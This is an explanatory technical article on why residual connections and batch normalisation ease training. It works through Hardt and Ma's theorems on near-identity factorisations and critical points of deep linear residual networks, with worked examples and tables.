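# Identity parameterisation, residual connections and the optimisation landscape: the Hardt-Ma theorem and its linearity assumptions

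## What are residual connections and batch normalisation, and why were they expected to make training easier?

A residual connection is a path that carries a layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output, so a layer that would otherwise compute h(x) computes x + h(x). Batch normalisation is a step between layers that rescales each number passing through the network to mean zero and variance one over a small batch of examples, then applies a learned scale and shift. Both took their present form in 2015 and made networks with many layers much easier to train. Residual connections remain standard. *GHC* (2026), a paper on the design of language models, gives x + F(x) as the usual form of a layer there, and according to *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026), some frontier models now run several such paths side by side.

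Why residual connections help is less settled. One possible explanation is that a network trains well when each layer can easily represent the identity map, the function that returns its input unchanged. In 2016 Moritz Hardt and Tengyu Ma turned this idea into a theorem about simplified networks that contain only matrix multiplications (*Identity Matters in Deep Learning*, revised 2018).

### Losses, gradients and critical points

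A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. In most of the experiments below, this function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves 3 unchanged and turns −2 into 0.

The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are, averaged over a set of examples. With squared error, a prediction of 3 where the right answer is 5 has a loss of 4. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves every weight against its slope. For the loss w² at w = 1, the slope is 2, so a step size (or learning rate) of 0.1 moves w to 0.8. In practice, engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slopes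 from a small random batch of examples at each step.

The optimisation landscape is the training loss seen as a surface over all possible weight settings. A critical point is a setting where the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops if it reaches one. For example, the one-weight loss 3w⁴ − 4w³ − 12w² + 32 has slope 12w(w − 2)(w + 1), which is zero at w = −1, 0 and 2. At w = 2 the loss is 0, the lowest value anywhere, so this is a global minimum. At w = −1 the loss is 27 and every nearby point has a higher loss, so this is a local minimum. It is called spurious because the loss is lower elsewhere. At w = 0 the loss is 32, a local maximum. Gradient descent with small steps from w = −2 converges to the spurious minimum.

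With two or more weights, a critical point can also be a saddle point, which is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) gives as its classical example the surface 5x² − y², which curves up along x and down along y at the origin. A saddle is strict if the second derivative is negative in some direction, as it is here. The surface x² − y⁴ also has a saddle at the origin, but it is not strict because the second derivative along y is zero there, which makes the way down much harder to detect locally.

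None of this matters if the loss is convex, because every critical point is then a global minimum. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface. The loss w² is convex, and so is the loss in ordinary linear regression. Neural networks have non-convex losses, which is why theorists care about their critical points.

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, and the spectral norm is the largest of them. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 3 and ½ triples vectors along one axis and halves them along the other, so its singular values are 3 and ½ and its spectral norm is 3. Hardt and Ma use the spectral norm to measure how far a layer is from the identity.

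### Deeper networks that fit worse

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that adding layers to a plain network, one without residual connections, can raise its training error, although a deeper network ought to fit its training data at least as well. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, the training error of plain networks rose with depth across 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers. At 110 layers it was above 60%, compared with 90% for random guessing. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes, a plain 18-layer network had a validation error of 27.94% and a 34-layer one had 28.54%. The difference is small, but the 34-layer network also had a higher training error throughout training.

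The larger network's higher training error is strange because overfitting can't explain it, since an overfitted network fits its training data well and new data badly. The larger network could behave exactly like the shallow one if it copied the 18 trained layers and every additional layer computed the identity. Plain ReLU layers can do this, because ReLU outputs are never negative and a layer whose weight matrix is the identity matrix passes such numbers through unchanged. Stochastic gradient descent did not find that solution or anything as good, so the failure lies in optimisation rather than in what the network can represent.

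The same paper also describes a case of real overfitting. A residual network with 1,202 layers reached a training error below 0.1% on CIFAR-10, about the same as a 110-layer one, but its test error was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for the 110-layer network. The authors attributed the gap to the larger network's 19.4 million weights, which they considered too many for such a small dataset.

The usual explanation for why deep networks were hard to train was the vanishing gradient, in which the gradient used to update early layers shrinks as it passes back through the later ones. He et al. doubted that this was the cause, because their plain networks used batch normalisation and the gradients they measured had healthy sizes. Training for three times as many steps did not remove the problem either. They guessed that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, and left the reason open.

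Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) checked this finding in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* by training residual networks with and without their shortcuts on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes over the data.

| Network | Starting learning rate | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 20 layers | 0.1 | 0.560% | 8.18% |
| Plain, 56 layers | 0.1 | 6.494% | 13.31% |
| Plain, 56 layers | 0.01 | 0.704% | 10.83% |
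| Plain, 110 layers | 0.01 | 8.732% | 16.44% |
| Residual, 20 layers | 0.1 | 0.286% | 7.37% |
| Residual, 56 layers | 0.1 | 0.052% | 5.89% |
| Residual, 110 layers | 0.1 | 0.042% | 5.79% |

At the higher learning rate, the 56-layer plain network misclassifies more than ten times as many training images as the 20-layer one. Reducing the starting rate by a factor of ten removes most of that gap, and the 56-layer network's training loss (0.024) is then slightly lower than the 20-layer network's (0.025). Much of the degradation at 56 layers was therefore due to step size. The degradation returns in deeper plain networks. At 110 layers the training error is still almost 9% at the low rate, and Li and colleagues could not train a 156-layer plain network even with very low rates. In the residual networks, training error falls with each increase in depth.

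### The residual block

The remedy that He and colleagues proposed changes what the weights stand for. Suppose the best function for a couple of layers to compute is H(x). Instead of fitting H directly, the layers fit the difference F(x) = H(x) − x, and the network adds x back afterwards. Their basic residual block has two weight matrices:

y = x + W₂ σ(W₁x)

where σ is the ReLU. The shortcut adds no weights and almost no computation, so a plain and a residual network of the same shape make a fair comparison.

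If all the weights are zero, two plain layers compute σ(W₂σ(W₁x)) = 0 for every input, while the residual block computes x + 0 = x. (The 2015 design applies another ReLU after the addition, but this leaves x unchanged because x is already the output of an earlier ReLU.) A residual network therefore behaves as if a zero block were absent, whereas a single zero layer in a plain network discards everything computed before it.

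The do-nothing layers in the copied solution from the degradation argument have zero weights in a residual network, but need a particular nonzero setting in a plain one. Engineers start training from small random weights centred on zero, and they usually add weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. Both practices favour the residual network, if doing little is a good default for a layer.

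He and colleagues expected that the best mapping for a layer would usually be closer to the identity than to the zero map, though they did not think it was ever exactly the identity. A search that starts from the identity would then have less far to go. As some support, they measured the typical size of each layer's response and found that it was generally smaller in residual networks than in plain ones, and smaller still in deeper residual networks. Each block of a deep residual network therefore changes its input only slightly. The degradation also disappeared in residual networks. On ImageNet, the 34-layer residual network had 25.03% error, against 27.88% for the 18-layer one. At 18 layers, the residual and plain networks were about equally accurate, but the residual one converged faster.

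In a follow-up, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, gave a second reason to expect easier training, one about signals. If nothing interferes with the skip path, the blocks unroll into a sum:

x_L = x_l + F(x_l) + F(x_{l+1}) + … + F(x_{L−1})

In a residual network, the value at any deep layer L is the value at any earlier layer l plus the sum of the corrections added between them. By the chain rule, the gradient at layer l is the gradient at layer L multiplied by (1 + the contribution of the corrections). The 1 passes the gradient at L back to l unchanged, no matter how small the weights are. In a plain network, the gradient is instead multiplied by every matrix between the two layers.

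The sum depends on the skip path being exactly the identity. If every shortcut halved its input, the signal along the skip path of a 110-layer network, which has 54 blocks, would shrink to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ of its original size, too little to be useful. He and colleagues tried this, and the network's error stayed above 20%. When they halved the correction as well, the network trained, but its error was 12.35%, compared with 6.61% for the original network. They also moved the normalisation and the ReLU to the front of each block, so that nothing acts on the skip path after the addition. With this arrangement, called pre-activation, they trained a 1,001-layer network to 4.62% error.

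### Batch normalisation

*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) addresses a different problem. Each layer receives its inputs from the layers before it, so the distribution of those inputs changes as the earlier layers' weights change during training. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift. Each layer has to keep adjusting to the changes. With a saturating nonlinearity such as the sigmoid, which flattens out for large positive or negative inputs, the shift can also move inputs into the flat regions, where the gradient is almost zero and the layer learns very slowly.

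Their fix works on one number in the layer at a time, across a mini-batch of examples:

1. Compute the mean and the variance of that number over the mini-batch.
2. Subtract the mean and divide by the square root of the variance (plus a tiny constant, to avoid dividing by zero).
3. Multiply the result by a learned scale γ and add a learned shift β.

If the number takes the values 1, 1, 5, 5 in a batch of four, the mean is 3 and the variance is 4, so the second step gives −1, −1, 1, 1. If training gives γ = 2 and β = 3, the third step returns 1, 1, 5, 5. Other values of γ and β would produce different outputs, but these two weights always set the mean and spread directly, instead of leaving them to depend on all the earlier layers. After training, the engineer replaces the batch statistics with averages over the training data, so that the output for one image does not depend on the other images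 in its batch.

In a standard layer, batch normalisation goes between the matrix multiplication and the nonlinearity. Ioffe and Szegedy reported that it allowed much higher learning rates and let a leading image classifier reach the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. Researchers have since disputed whether it works by reducing internal covariate shift, though nobody seriously doubts the speed-up.

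### Two claims about the identity

Ioffe and Szegedy included the scale and shift in the third step so that the normalising step could represent the identity, which looks much like the purpose of a residual connection. Setting γ to the standard deviation and β to the mean, as in the example above, undoes the normalisation. They worried that without γ and β, a sigmoid would receive only inputs near zero, where it is almost a straight line, and the network could represent less than before.

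That claim applies only to the inserted step, not to the layer around it. If a plain layer computes ReLU(BN(Wx)) and W is zero, then Wx is zero for every example in the batch. The normalised value is also zero, so the layer outputs ReLU(β), the same constant for every input. By contrast, the residual block that He and colleagues designed returns its input when its weights are zero.

Hardt and Ma connect both ideas to one design principle, that a layer should be able to "easily express the identity transformation". They credit batch normalisation with having "partially addressed" the problem and residual networks with making the idea explicit. "Partially" seems about right, perhaps a little generous. They describe batch normalisation as whitening with a learned mean and covariance, but Ioffe and Szegedy normalise each feature separately. They avoided full whitening, which would also remove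 the correlations between features, because they judged that it would take too much computation. Normalising each feature keeps the signal well scaled but does not bring the identity any closer to zero weights.

### The conjecture

The principle is the conjecture that a deep network's training objective is easier to optimise if each layer can easily express the identity function. It does not concern accuracy on new data or require the residual network to represent more functions than the plain one.

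"Easily" carries a lot of weight here, as He and colleagues showed in their 2016 paper, perhaps without meaning to. They replaced the plain shortcut in the 110-layer network with more flexible ones. One was a learned linear map, a 1×1 convolution. Another was a gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies the shortcut. Both can be set to act as the identity, so these networks can represent everything the original can, and they have extra weights on top. Both had higher training error all the same, and the test error went from 6.61% to 12.22% with the convolution and to 12.86% with a gate that started half open. When the gate started almost fully open, so that the shortcut was nearly the identity from the first step, the error was 6.91%. Having the identity somewhere among the possible settings is evidently not enough. It has to be close to where training begins. (The effect also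 needs many blocks. On ImageNet, with 34 layers and only 16 blocks, learned linear maps on all the shortcuts did slightly better than plain ones.)

"Easier to optimise" is vaguer still. It could mean that the landscape has no spurious local minima or bad saddle points, or that gradient descent from a typical initialisation reaches a low loss in fewer steps. Descent can be very slow on a flat surface even if it has no bad critical points, and bad critical points do no harm if descent never goes near them. The experiments above measure how far training got, so they bear on the second meaning. Hardt and Ma's theorem is about the first. For linear networks whose layers all stay close to the identity, every critical point is a global minimum.

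*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) lists two rival explanations of the same experiments alongside the identity view. One is that a residual network behaves like an ensemble of many paths of different lengths, with the short paths carrying most of the gradient. The other is that a very deep residual network approximates a differential equation. Any of the three might explain why the training errors fall, which is one reason to want a proof of a precise claim.

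### Why theorists turned to linear networks

Hardt and Ma say plainly that general nonlinear networks are beyond current methods in optimisation theory. So they, like many others, removed the nonlinearity. A deep linear network, as Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, define it, maps x to W_n ⋯ W₂W₁x, a product of weight matrices and nothing else. The linear residual network writes each factor as the identity plus a correction:

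(I + A_ℓ) ⋯ (I + A₂)(I + A₁)x

A deep linear network is a poor model of data. Its matrices multiply out to a single matrix, so a hundred layers can represent no more than one, and Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, concede that such a network will do badly on any complex real problem. They studied how it trains. During gradient descent, its loss sits on long plateaus and then drops suddenly, much as the loss of a nonlinear network does, but the mathematics is simple enough to solve. Their formulas for the linear case were a reasonable approximation to the actual learning curves of a small network with tanh nonlinearities, though they warn that this probably depends on the task. Theorists still study deep linear networks, and *ANCRe* (2026) notes that theoretical understanding of residual connections often comes from comparing these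 networks with their residual counterparts.

In the 2015 paper, however, Kaiming He and colleagues note that a block with only one weight layer, x + W₁x, is much like an ordinary linear layer, and that they had seen no advantage from it. Linear residual networks use exactly this block, so theorems about them don't cover the blocks that produced the gains on ImageNet, which had a nonlinearity inside.

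The linear model is not trivial because its loss, although convex in the overall matrix, is not convex in the separate factors. *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe, 2014) gives an example in which y = w₁w₂x is trained to output 1 when x = 1, so the loss is (1 − w₁w₂)². The loss is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0), whereas a convex loss would also be zero there. The slopes, −2w₂(1 − w₁w₂) and −2w₁(1 − w₁w₂), both vanish at the origin, so it is a critical point. Moving away from the origin lowers the loss along w₁ = w₂ and raises it along w₁ = −w₂, so the origin is a saddle.

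Cohen and Razin show that the same thing happens for matrices at any depth of two or more. Their argument assumes that the zero map is not the best linear fit to the data, which is true in any problem worth solving. When every weight matrix is zero, the gradient is also zero, because the derivative with respect to each matrix contains all the others as factors. If the loss were convex in the weight matrices, this point would be a global minimum. But the network there computes the zero map, which is not the best fit, so the loss cannot be convex.

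The loss gets flatter around this point as depth increases. With every weight at 0.1, the slope in each weight of the two-factor loss above is about 0.2 in size. With three factors it is about 0.02, and with ten it is about 0.000000002. A plain linear network that starts with weights near zero therefore starts in this flat region, next to a bad critical point.

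## Can a deep linear network fit any linear map while every layer stays close to the identity?

A linear residual network with small weights starts training well away from that flat region. But Hardt and Ma's theorem about critical points is of little use unless networks with near-identity layers can also fit the data. It isn't obvious that they can, because the target map might reverse the direction of every input or stretch some inputs a thousandfold, while each layer may change its input only a little. Hardt and Ma therefore first prove that a good solution exists with every layer near the identity, if the network is deep enough and the target has a positive determinant.

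### The regression problem

The task is linear regression. Each input x is a vector of d numbers, and its label is

y = Rx + ξ

where R is a fixed d × d matrix that the learner does not know, and ξ is noise whose d entries are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The network predicts (I + A_ℓ) ⋯ (I + A₁)x, and the loss is the squared error. Hardt and Ma work with the population risk, the expected loss over the whole distribution of inputs and noise, which lets them ignore the effects of a finite training set.

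Let D be the product of the layers, minus R. The error on one example is Dx − ξ. Because the noise is independent of x and averages to zero, the cross term in the expected square is zero, and the risk is the average of ‖Dx‖² plus d. No network can have a risk below d, and any network whose layers multiply to R has a risk of exactly d.

If the corrections A_i can be any size, a single layer can fit R, with A₁ = R − I and every other A_i equal to zero. But A₁ may then be far from zero. For R = −I, it is −2I, which has spectral norm 2. Keeping every layer close to the identity depends on how evenly the network can spread the change from I to R across its layers.

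### Theorem 2.1

The determinant of a matrix is the factor by which it multiplies volumes, with a minus sign if it turns space into its mirror image. Let σ_max(R) and σ_min(R) be the largest and smallest singular values of R, and let γ be the larger of |log σ_max(R)| and |log σ_min(R)|, using natural logarithms. A rotation has γ = 0, and the diagonal matrix diag(4, 1/4) has γ = log 4 ≈ 1.386.

Hardt and Ma's Theorem 2.1 is then as follows. If det(R) > 0 and ℓ ≥ 3γ, the population risk has a global minimum at which every A_i has spectral norm at most

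(4π + 3γ)/ℓ

Doubling the depth halves the bound. The bound does not depend on the dimension d, so a target with a thousand inputs needs no more layers to get the same bound than one with two inputs and the same γ.

Since γ is a logarithm, it also stays fairly small for targets that stretch some directions far more than others. Rescaling the labels can make it smaller still. For example, diag(16, 1) has γ ≈ 2.77, but dividing all the labels by 4 turns the target into diag(4, 1/4) and halves γ. After the best such rescaling, γ is half the logarithm of the condition number σ_max(R)/σ_min(R), so even a condition number of a million gives a γ of only about 6.9.

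### Stretching: take the ℓ-th root

The proof is short if R is symmetric positive definite, meaning that it stretches or shrinks space along perpendicular axes without turning or flipping anything. Such a matrix has the form R = UZUᵀ, where the columns of U are the axes and Z is diagonal with positive entries z₁, …, z_d. Let every layer be the ℓ-th root of R:

I + A_i = U Z^(1/ℓ) Uᵀ

When the layers multiply, each Uᵀ cancels the U next to it, and the product is UZUᵀ = R. The norm of each A_i is the largest value of |z^(1/ℓ) − 1| over the entries z. Since z^(1/ℓ) = e^((log z)/ℓ), and |e^x − 1| ≤ 3|x| whenever |x| ≤ 1, the norm is at most 3γ/ℓ. (The 3 is generous, as 1.72 would do.)

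With ℓ = 10 layers, the map R = diag(4, 1/4) is the product of ten identical layers, each equal to diag(4^0.1, 0.25^0.1) ≈ diag(1.149, 0.871). Each layer therefore differs from the identity by about diag(0.149, −0.129), which has spectral norm 0.149.

No ten-layer network can fit this target with smaller corrections. If every correction has norm at most τ, each layer stretches a vector by at most a factor of 1 + τ, and ten layers stretch it by at most (1 + τ)^10. To reach a factor of 4, τ must be at least 4^0.1 − 1, which is again 0.149. The same argument at other depths shows that the corrections cannot shrink faster than 1/ℓ, so the rate in Theorem 2.1 cannot be improved.

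### Turning: cut the angle into small pieces

The target R = −I in two dimensions changes no lengths, so γ = 0, but taking the tenth root of each diagonal entry fails because −1 has no real tenth root. However, −I is a rotation by 180°, so ten layers that each rotate by 18° (π/10) produce it. Hardt and Ma note that their proof would be much easier if the layers could have complex entries.

A rotation by an angle θ moves a point at distance 1 from the origin a distance of 2 sin(θ/2). Each layer rotates by 18°, so each correction has norm 2 sin 9° ≈ 0.313. This is almost the smallest possible norm. A correction of norm τ can turn a vector by at most arcsin τ, and ten of them must turn it through 180°, so τ must be at least sin 18° ≈ 0.309.

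Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018) prove in *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations* that, for any even number of layers, gradient descent that starts with every layer at the identity never finds this factorisation. Even for linear residual networks, convergence results come with conditions. Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, need a bound on the products of the layers during training.

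In both examples all ten layers are the same matrix, but this is not always possible. *Momentum Residual Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example diag(−1, −λ), where λ is positive and not equal to 1. This matrix has a positive determinant but no real square root, so no even number of equal layers can produce it. With an odd number, each layer would need an entry of −1 and so a correction of norm at least 2.

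Unequal layers solve the problem. For λ = 4, four layers of diag(1, √2) multiply to diag(1, 4), and six further layers, each a 30° rotation, multiply to a half-turn. The product of all ten layers is diag(−1, −4), and no correction has a norm above 0.52.

Stretches can also be combined to produce rotations. According to *The factorization of matrices into products of positive definite factors* (2025), any 2 × 2 matrix with positive determinant is a product of at most six positive definite matrices. Taking roots of each factor would give near-identity layers from the easy positive definite case alone, at least in two dimensions. Hardt and Ma instead handle stretching and rotation separately, which works in any dimension.

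### The general proof

1. Write R = UKVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. Here U and V preserve lengths, and K is diagonal with the singular values of R as its entries. Since det(R) and det(K) are positive, det(U) and det(V) are either both 1 or both −1. If both are −1, flip the sign of the first column of each. The product stays the same and both determinants become 1.
2. Choose perpendicular axes along which U breaks up into separate actions on planes and single lines. In each plane U is a rotation or a reflection, and along each line it multiplies by 1 or −1.
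3. Cut each rotation into q equal turns. No angle exceeds π, so each turn has a correction of norm at most π/q. Write each reflection as a rotation combined with a sign flip along one axis, cut the rotation in the same way, and set the flip aside.
4. Pair up the flips. Rotations have determinant 1 and so does U, so the number of flips is even. Two flips along different axes make a half-turn in the plane of those axes, just like −I above. Cut each half-turn into q turns of π/q.
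5. Steps 3 and 4 together write U as 2q layers. Do the same for Vᵀ.
6. Take the p-th root of K, as in the easy case. This gives p layers with corrections of norm at most 3γ/p.

One layer can rotate every plane at once because the planes do not interact, and the norm of its correction is the largest of the norms for the individual planes. The bound therefore does not depend on d.

The total number of layers, p + 4q, must equal ℓ. Hardt and Ma choose p = 3γℓ/(4π + 3γ) and q = πℓ/(4π + 3γ), which satisfy this constraint and make π/q and 3γ/p both equal to (4π + 3γ)/ℓ.

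The argument has two small gaps, neither of which matters much. First, these values of p and q are usually not whole numbers, but Hardt and Ma say in a footnote that rounding them changes the bound by a small constant factor. Second, the exponential inequality in step 6 needs p ≥ γ, which works out to ℓ ≥ γ + 4π/3. For small γ, this requires more layers than the stated condition ℓ ≥ 3γ. But whenever p < γ, the bound is above 3, which is too large to be useful.

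### Why the determinant must be positive

Suppose A has spectral norm below 1. Then I + tA is invertible for every t between 0 and 1, because tA maps every nonzero vector to a shorter one, which can't cancel it. As t goes from 0 to 1, the determinant of I + tA starts at 1, changes continuously and never reaches zero, so det(I + A) is positive. Determinants multiply, so a network whose layers all have this form has a positive determinant at any depth.

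In one dimension, each layer multiplies its input by 1 + a with |a| < 1. This factor is always positive, so the network cannot fit y = −x and can at best shrink its output towards zero.

*A Lie algebra view of matrix splittings* (2025) traces the obstacle to the matrix's orthogonal factor. This factor has determinant −1 when the matrix has negative determinant, but every orthogonal matrix close enough to the identity has determinant +1.

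The restriction also applies to nonlinear layers. *Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) proves that if g always changes by less than a fixed fraction, below 1, of the change in its input, then the matrix of derivatives of x + g(x) has a positive determinant at every point. In *Representing smooth functions as compositions of near-identity functions*, Bartlett, Evans and Long (2018) extend Theorem 2.1 to smooth invertible maps and call the sign condition "an unavoidable topological constraint".

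When det(R) is negative, Hardt and Ma add a dimension to the data. For each example, they draw an independent standard normal number b, then append b to the input and −b to the label. The new target matrix is R with an extra diagonal entry of −1, so its determinant is −det(R). The extra singular value is 1, which leaves γ unchanged.

For the one-dimensional target y = −x, the enlarged target is −I in two dimensions, which is the half-turn from the earlier example. The network can negate a number by rotating it through the added dimension.

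If d is odd, a simpler fix is to change the sign of every label, since det(−R) = −det(R). Either method requires knowing the sign of det(R) or training both versions.

Neither method helps if det(R) is zero, because the altered matrix then has determinant zero as well. In that case γ is infinite, and a network of invertible layers can only approximate the target. A close approximation does not need very many layers, though. If the largest singular value is 1 and the zero singular value is replaced with 0.001, γ is about 6.9, and the bound in Theorem 2.1 falls below 1 at 34 layers.

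### How deep is deep enough?

Hardt and Ma's theorem about critical points covers the near-identity region, where every A_i has spectral norm at most some τ below 1. Theorem 2.1 guarantees a global minimum in that region only if (4π + 3γ)/ℓ is below 1. For diag(4, 1/4), 4π + 3γ is about 16.7, so this requires at least 17 layers. With 5 to 16 layers, Theorem 2.1 still applies, but its bound on the spectral norms is above 1, so it doesn't show that the solution lies in the region.

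The factorisations above do much better than the bound:

| Target R | γ | Bound at 10 layers | Largest norm found at 10 layers | Depth at which the bound falls below 1 | Depth at which the explicit layers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(4, 1/4) | 1.386 | 1.67 | 0.149 | 17 | 3 |
| −I | 0 | 1.26 | 0.313 | 13 | 4 |
| diag(−1, −4) | 1.386 | 1.67 | 0.518 | 17 | 7 |

Hardt and Ma say they did not try to optimise the constants, and most of the slack comes from the 4π. The proof sets aside 4q layers for rotation even when R involves none, as with diag(4, 1/4). It also handles U and Vᵀ separately, although their rotations can partly or wholly cancel.

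A better starting point is the polar decomposition, R = QP, a single stretch P followed by a single rotation Q. Bartlett, Helmbold and Long use it to build what they call a balanced factorisation. Each of the ℓ layers does 1/ℓ of the rotation and 1/ℓ of the stretching, and the stretch directions are adjusted for the rotation that other layers do.

Even without balancing, the polar decomposition closes most of the gap. A rotation in any dimension consists of turns of at most 180° in separate planes, so four layers can perform them all in steps of at most 45°, with corrections of norm at most 0.77. If the singular values of R lie between 1/4 and 4, three more layers can do the stretching, with corrections of norm at most 0.59. Every such R with a positive determinant therefore has a seven-layer factorisation inside the near-identity region, whereas Theorem 2.1 requires up to 17 layers. For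 a condition number of a million, after rescaling, the same construction needs 14 layers instead of 34.

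## Why are there no bad critical points near the identity?

With enough layers and a target matrix with positive determinant, the near-identity region contains a global minimum. Gradient descent could still stall there if the region contained critical points with a higher loss. Hardt and Ma rule this out in Theorem 2.2, which shows that, for any τ below 1, a critical point of the population risk is a global minimum if every correction A_i has spectral norm at most τ. The theorem holds at any depth, and it excludes bad saddle points as well as spurious local minima.

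The proof is short and uses the same fact as the determinant argument above, that I + A is invertible whenever A has norm below 1.

### The proof

As before, let D be the product of the layers minus R, so that the risk is the average of ‖Dx‖² plus d. Let Σ be the average of xxᵀ, the matrix that records how large the input features are and how they vary together. Averaging ‖Dx‖² over the inputs gives

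f(A) = ‖DΣ^(1/2)‖² + d

where Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix, with no negative eigenvalues, whose square is Σ. The norm here is the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the squared entries. If the features are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance one, Σ is the identity and the excess risk is the sum of the squared entries of D.

Now pick one layer, A_i. Write P for the product of the layers after it and Q for the product of the layers before it, so the whole network is P(I + A_i)Q. If A_i changes by a small matrix Δ, then D changes by PΔQ. Expanding the square, the risk changes by

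2⟨DΣ^(1/2), PΔQΣ^(1/2)⟩ = 2⟨PᵀDΣQᵀ, Δ⟩

plus a term in Δ², where ⟨M, N⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The gradient is whatever multiplies Δ:

∂f/∂A_i = 2PᵀDΣQᵀ

At a critical point this matrix is zero. Every layer in the region is invertible, so P and Q are too, and multiplying by their inverses leaves DΣ = 0. If Σ is also invertible, D is zero. The layers then multiply to exactly R, and the risk is d, the lowest possible value.

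The argument uses the gradient with respect to only one layer. If the other layers are held fixed, the output is linear in the remaining layer, so the loss is convex in it. Because P and Q are invertible, setting I + A_i to P⁻¹RQ⁻¹ would make the whole network compute R. (This setting might be far from the identity, but the argument does not need the layer to move there.) So the one-layer problem has the same minimum loss as the full problem, and if the gradient with respect to that layer is zero, the network has already reached it.

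The same gradient formula holds for a plain linear network, with W_j in place of I + A_j, but here P and Q can be singular or nearly singular. With ten scalar weights of 0.1 and a target of 1, the slope in each weight is about 0.000000002. If the ten corrections A_j are 0.1 instead, each factor is 1.1, the network multiplies its input by 2.59, and the slope is about 7.5.

### How steep the loss must be

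Theorem 2.2 leaves open how small the gradient can get at points that are not critical, and gradient descent is slow wherever the gradient is tiny. Hardt and Ma therefore prove a stronger statement, their inequality (2.3), for every point in the region:

‖∇f(A)‖² ≥ 4ℓ(1 − τ)^(2ℓ−2) σ_min(Σ) (f(A) − C_opt)

The left side is the sum of the squared slopes over all the weights, σ_min(Σ) is the smallest singular value of Σ, and C_opt is the lowest attainable risk. This is a gradient-dominance, or Polyak-Łojasiewicz, inequality. With a single weight w, the loss w² has squared slope 4w², so it satisfies the inequality with constant 4. The loss w⁴ also has its only critical point at its minimum, but its squared slope is 16w⁶, which is 16w² times the loss. That factor shrinks to zero near the minimum, so no positive constant works and gradient descent becomes very slow there.

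The derivation follows the proof above but keeps track of sizes:

1. For any vector v, ‖(I + A_j)v‖ ≥ ‖v‖ − ‖A_jv‖ ≥ (1 − τ)‖v‖. So each layer shrinks a vector at most by the factor 1 − τ.
2. P and Q contain ℓ − 1 layers between them, so the gradient for layer i has norm at least 2(1 − τ)^(ℓ−1)‖DΣ‖.
3. Since DΣ is DΣ^(1/2) times Σ^(1/2), its norm is at least σ_min(Σ)^(1/2) ‖DΣ^(1/2)‖.
4. Square this and add up the ℓ layers. The square of ‖DΣ^(1/2)‖ is the excess risk, which gives (2.3).

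Step 3 of Hardt and Ma's printed proof has a small error. It uses the intermediate quantity σ_min(Σ)‖D‖, which can be too small for the next line to follow. Bounding ‖DΣ‖ directly in terms of ‖DΣ^(1/2)‖ avoids the problem, and the final inequality is correct.

Now let the region shrink with depth, as Theorem 2.1 allows, by setting τ = c/ℓ. As ℓ grows, (1 − c/ℓ)^(2ℓ−2) tends to e^(−2c), so the constant in (2.3) approaches

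4ℓe^(−2c) σ_min(Σ)

This grows with depth, but c appears in an exponent. Theorem 2.1 gives c = 4π + 3γ for a general target and 3γ for a symmetric positive definite one. The difference of 4π changes the constant by a factor of e^(8π), about 80 billion. The table below gives the constant in (2.3) for the target diag(4, 1/4) with Σ = I. The last column uses τ = 4^(1/ℓ) − 1, the smallest value for which the region contains a solution.

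| Layers | τ = (4π + 3γ)/ℓ | τ = 3γ/ℓ | Smallest possible τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶ | 0.0086 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.089 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.97 | 250 |

The numbers in the first column are useless in practice, but this is due to the slack in Theorem 2.1 rather than the landscape. The last column is close to the exact local constant, which is about 25.7 at the solution with 100 equal layers. Similarly, for the rotation target −I, the general constant c = 4π gives about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per layer, while equal turns need only c = π, which gives about 0.0075 per layer.

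The bound also weakens as the condition number κ of the target R grows. With c = 3γ and the best rescaling of the labels, e^(−2c) is 1/κ³. For a symmetric positive definite target with κ = 1,000, this reduces the bound by a factor of a billion, even without the 4π term in c.

The effect of a small constant depends on how the convergence proof uses the inequality. Xu, Min and colleagues (2025) go through the standard argument in *A Local Polyak-Łojasiewicz and Descent Lemma of Gradient Descent*. If the gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved, then gradient descent with step size 1/K multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − μ/K at each step, where μ is half the constant in (2.3). With the 100-layer value from the first column, this bound guarantees that the excess loss halves only after about 19 trillion steps, even if K were as low as 1. In *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper*, a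 retrospective on the 2016 article that popularised the inequality's name, Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2026) recall that Francis Bach raised this objection in 2015. He pointed out that with a small enough constant, the exponential guarantee is worse than the ordinary slow one for convex functions over any realistic number of steps.

The factor ℓ also helps less than it appears to. With scalar layers, target 1 and small corrections, the loss is roughly (a₁ + … + a_ℓ)². The constant is 4ℓ, but the curvature when all the weights move together is 2ℓ, so gradient descent becomes unstable once the step size exceeds 1/ℓ, and this smaller step cancels the benefit of the steeper slope.

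All of this applies only while the weights stay in the region, and Hardt and Ma point out that Theorem 2.2 does not ensure that they do. For example, Bartlett and colleagues proved that descent can fail when the target is −I.

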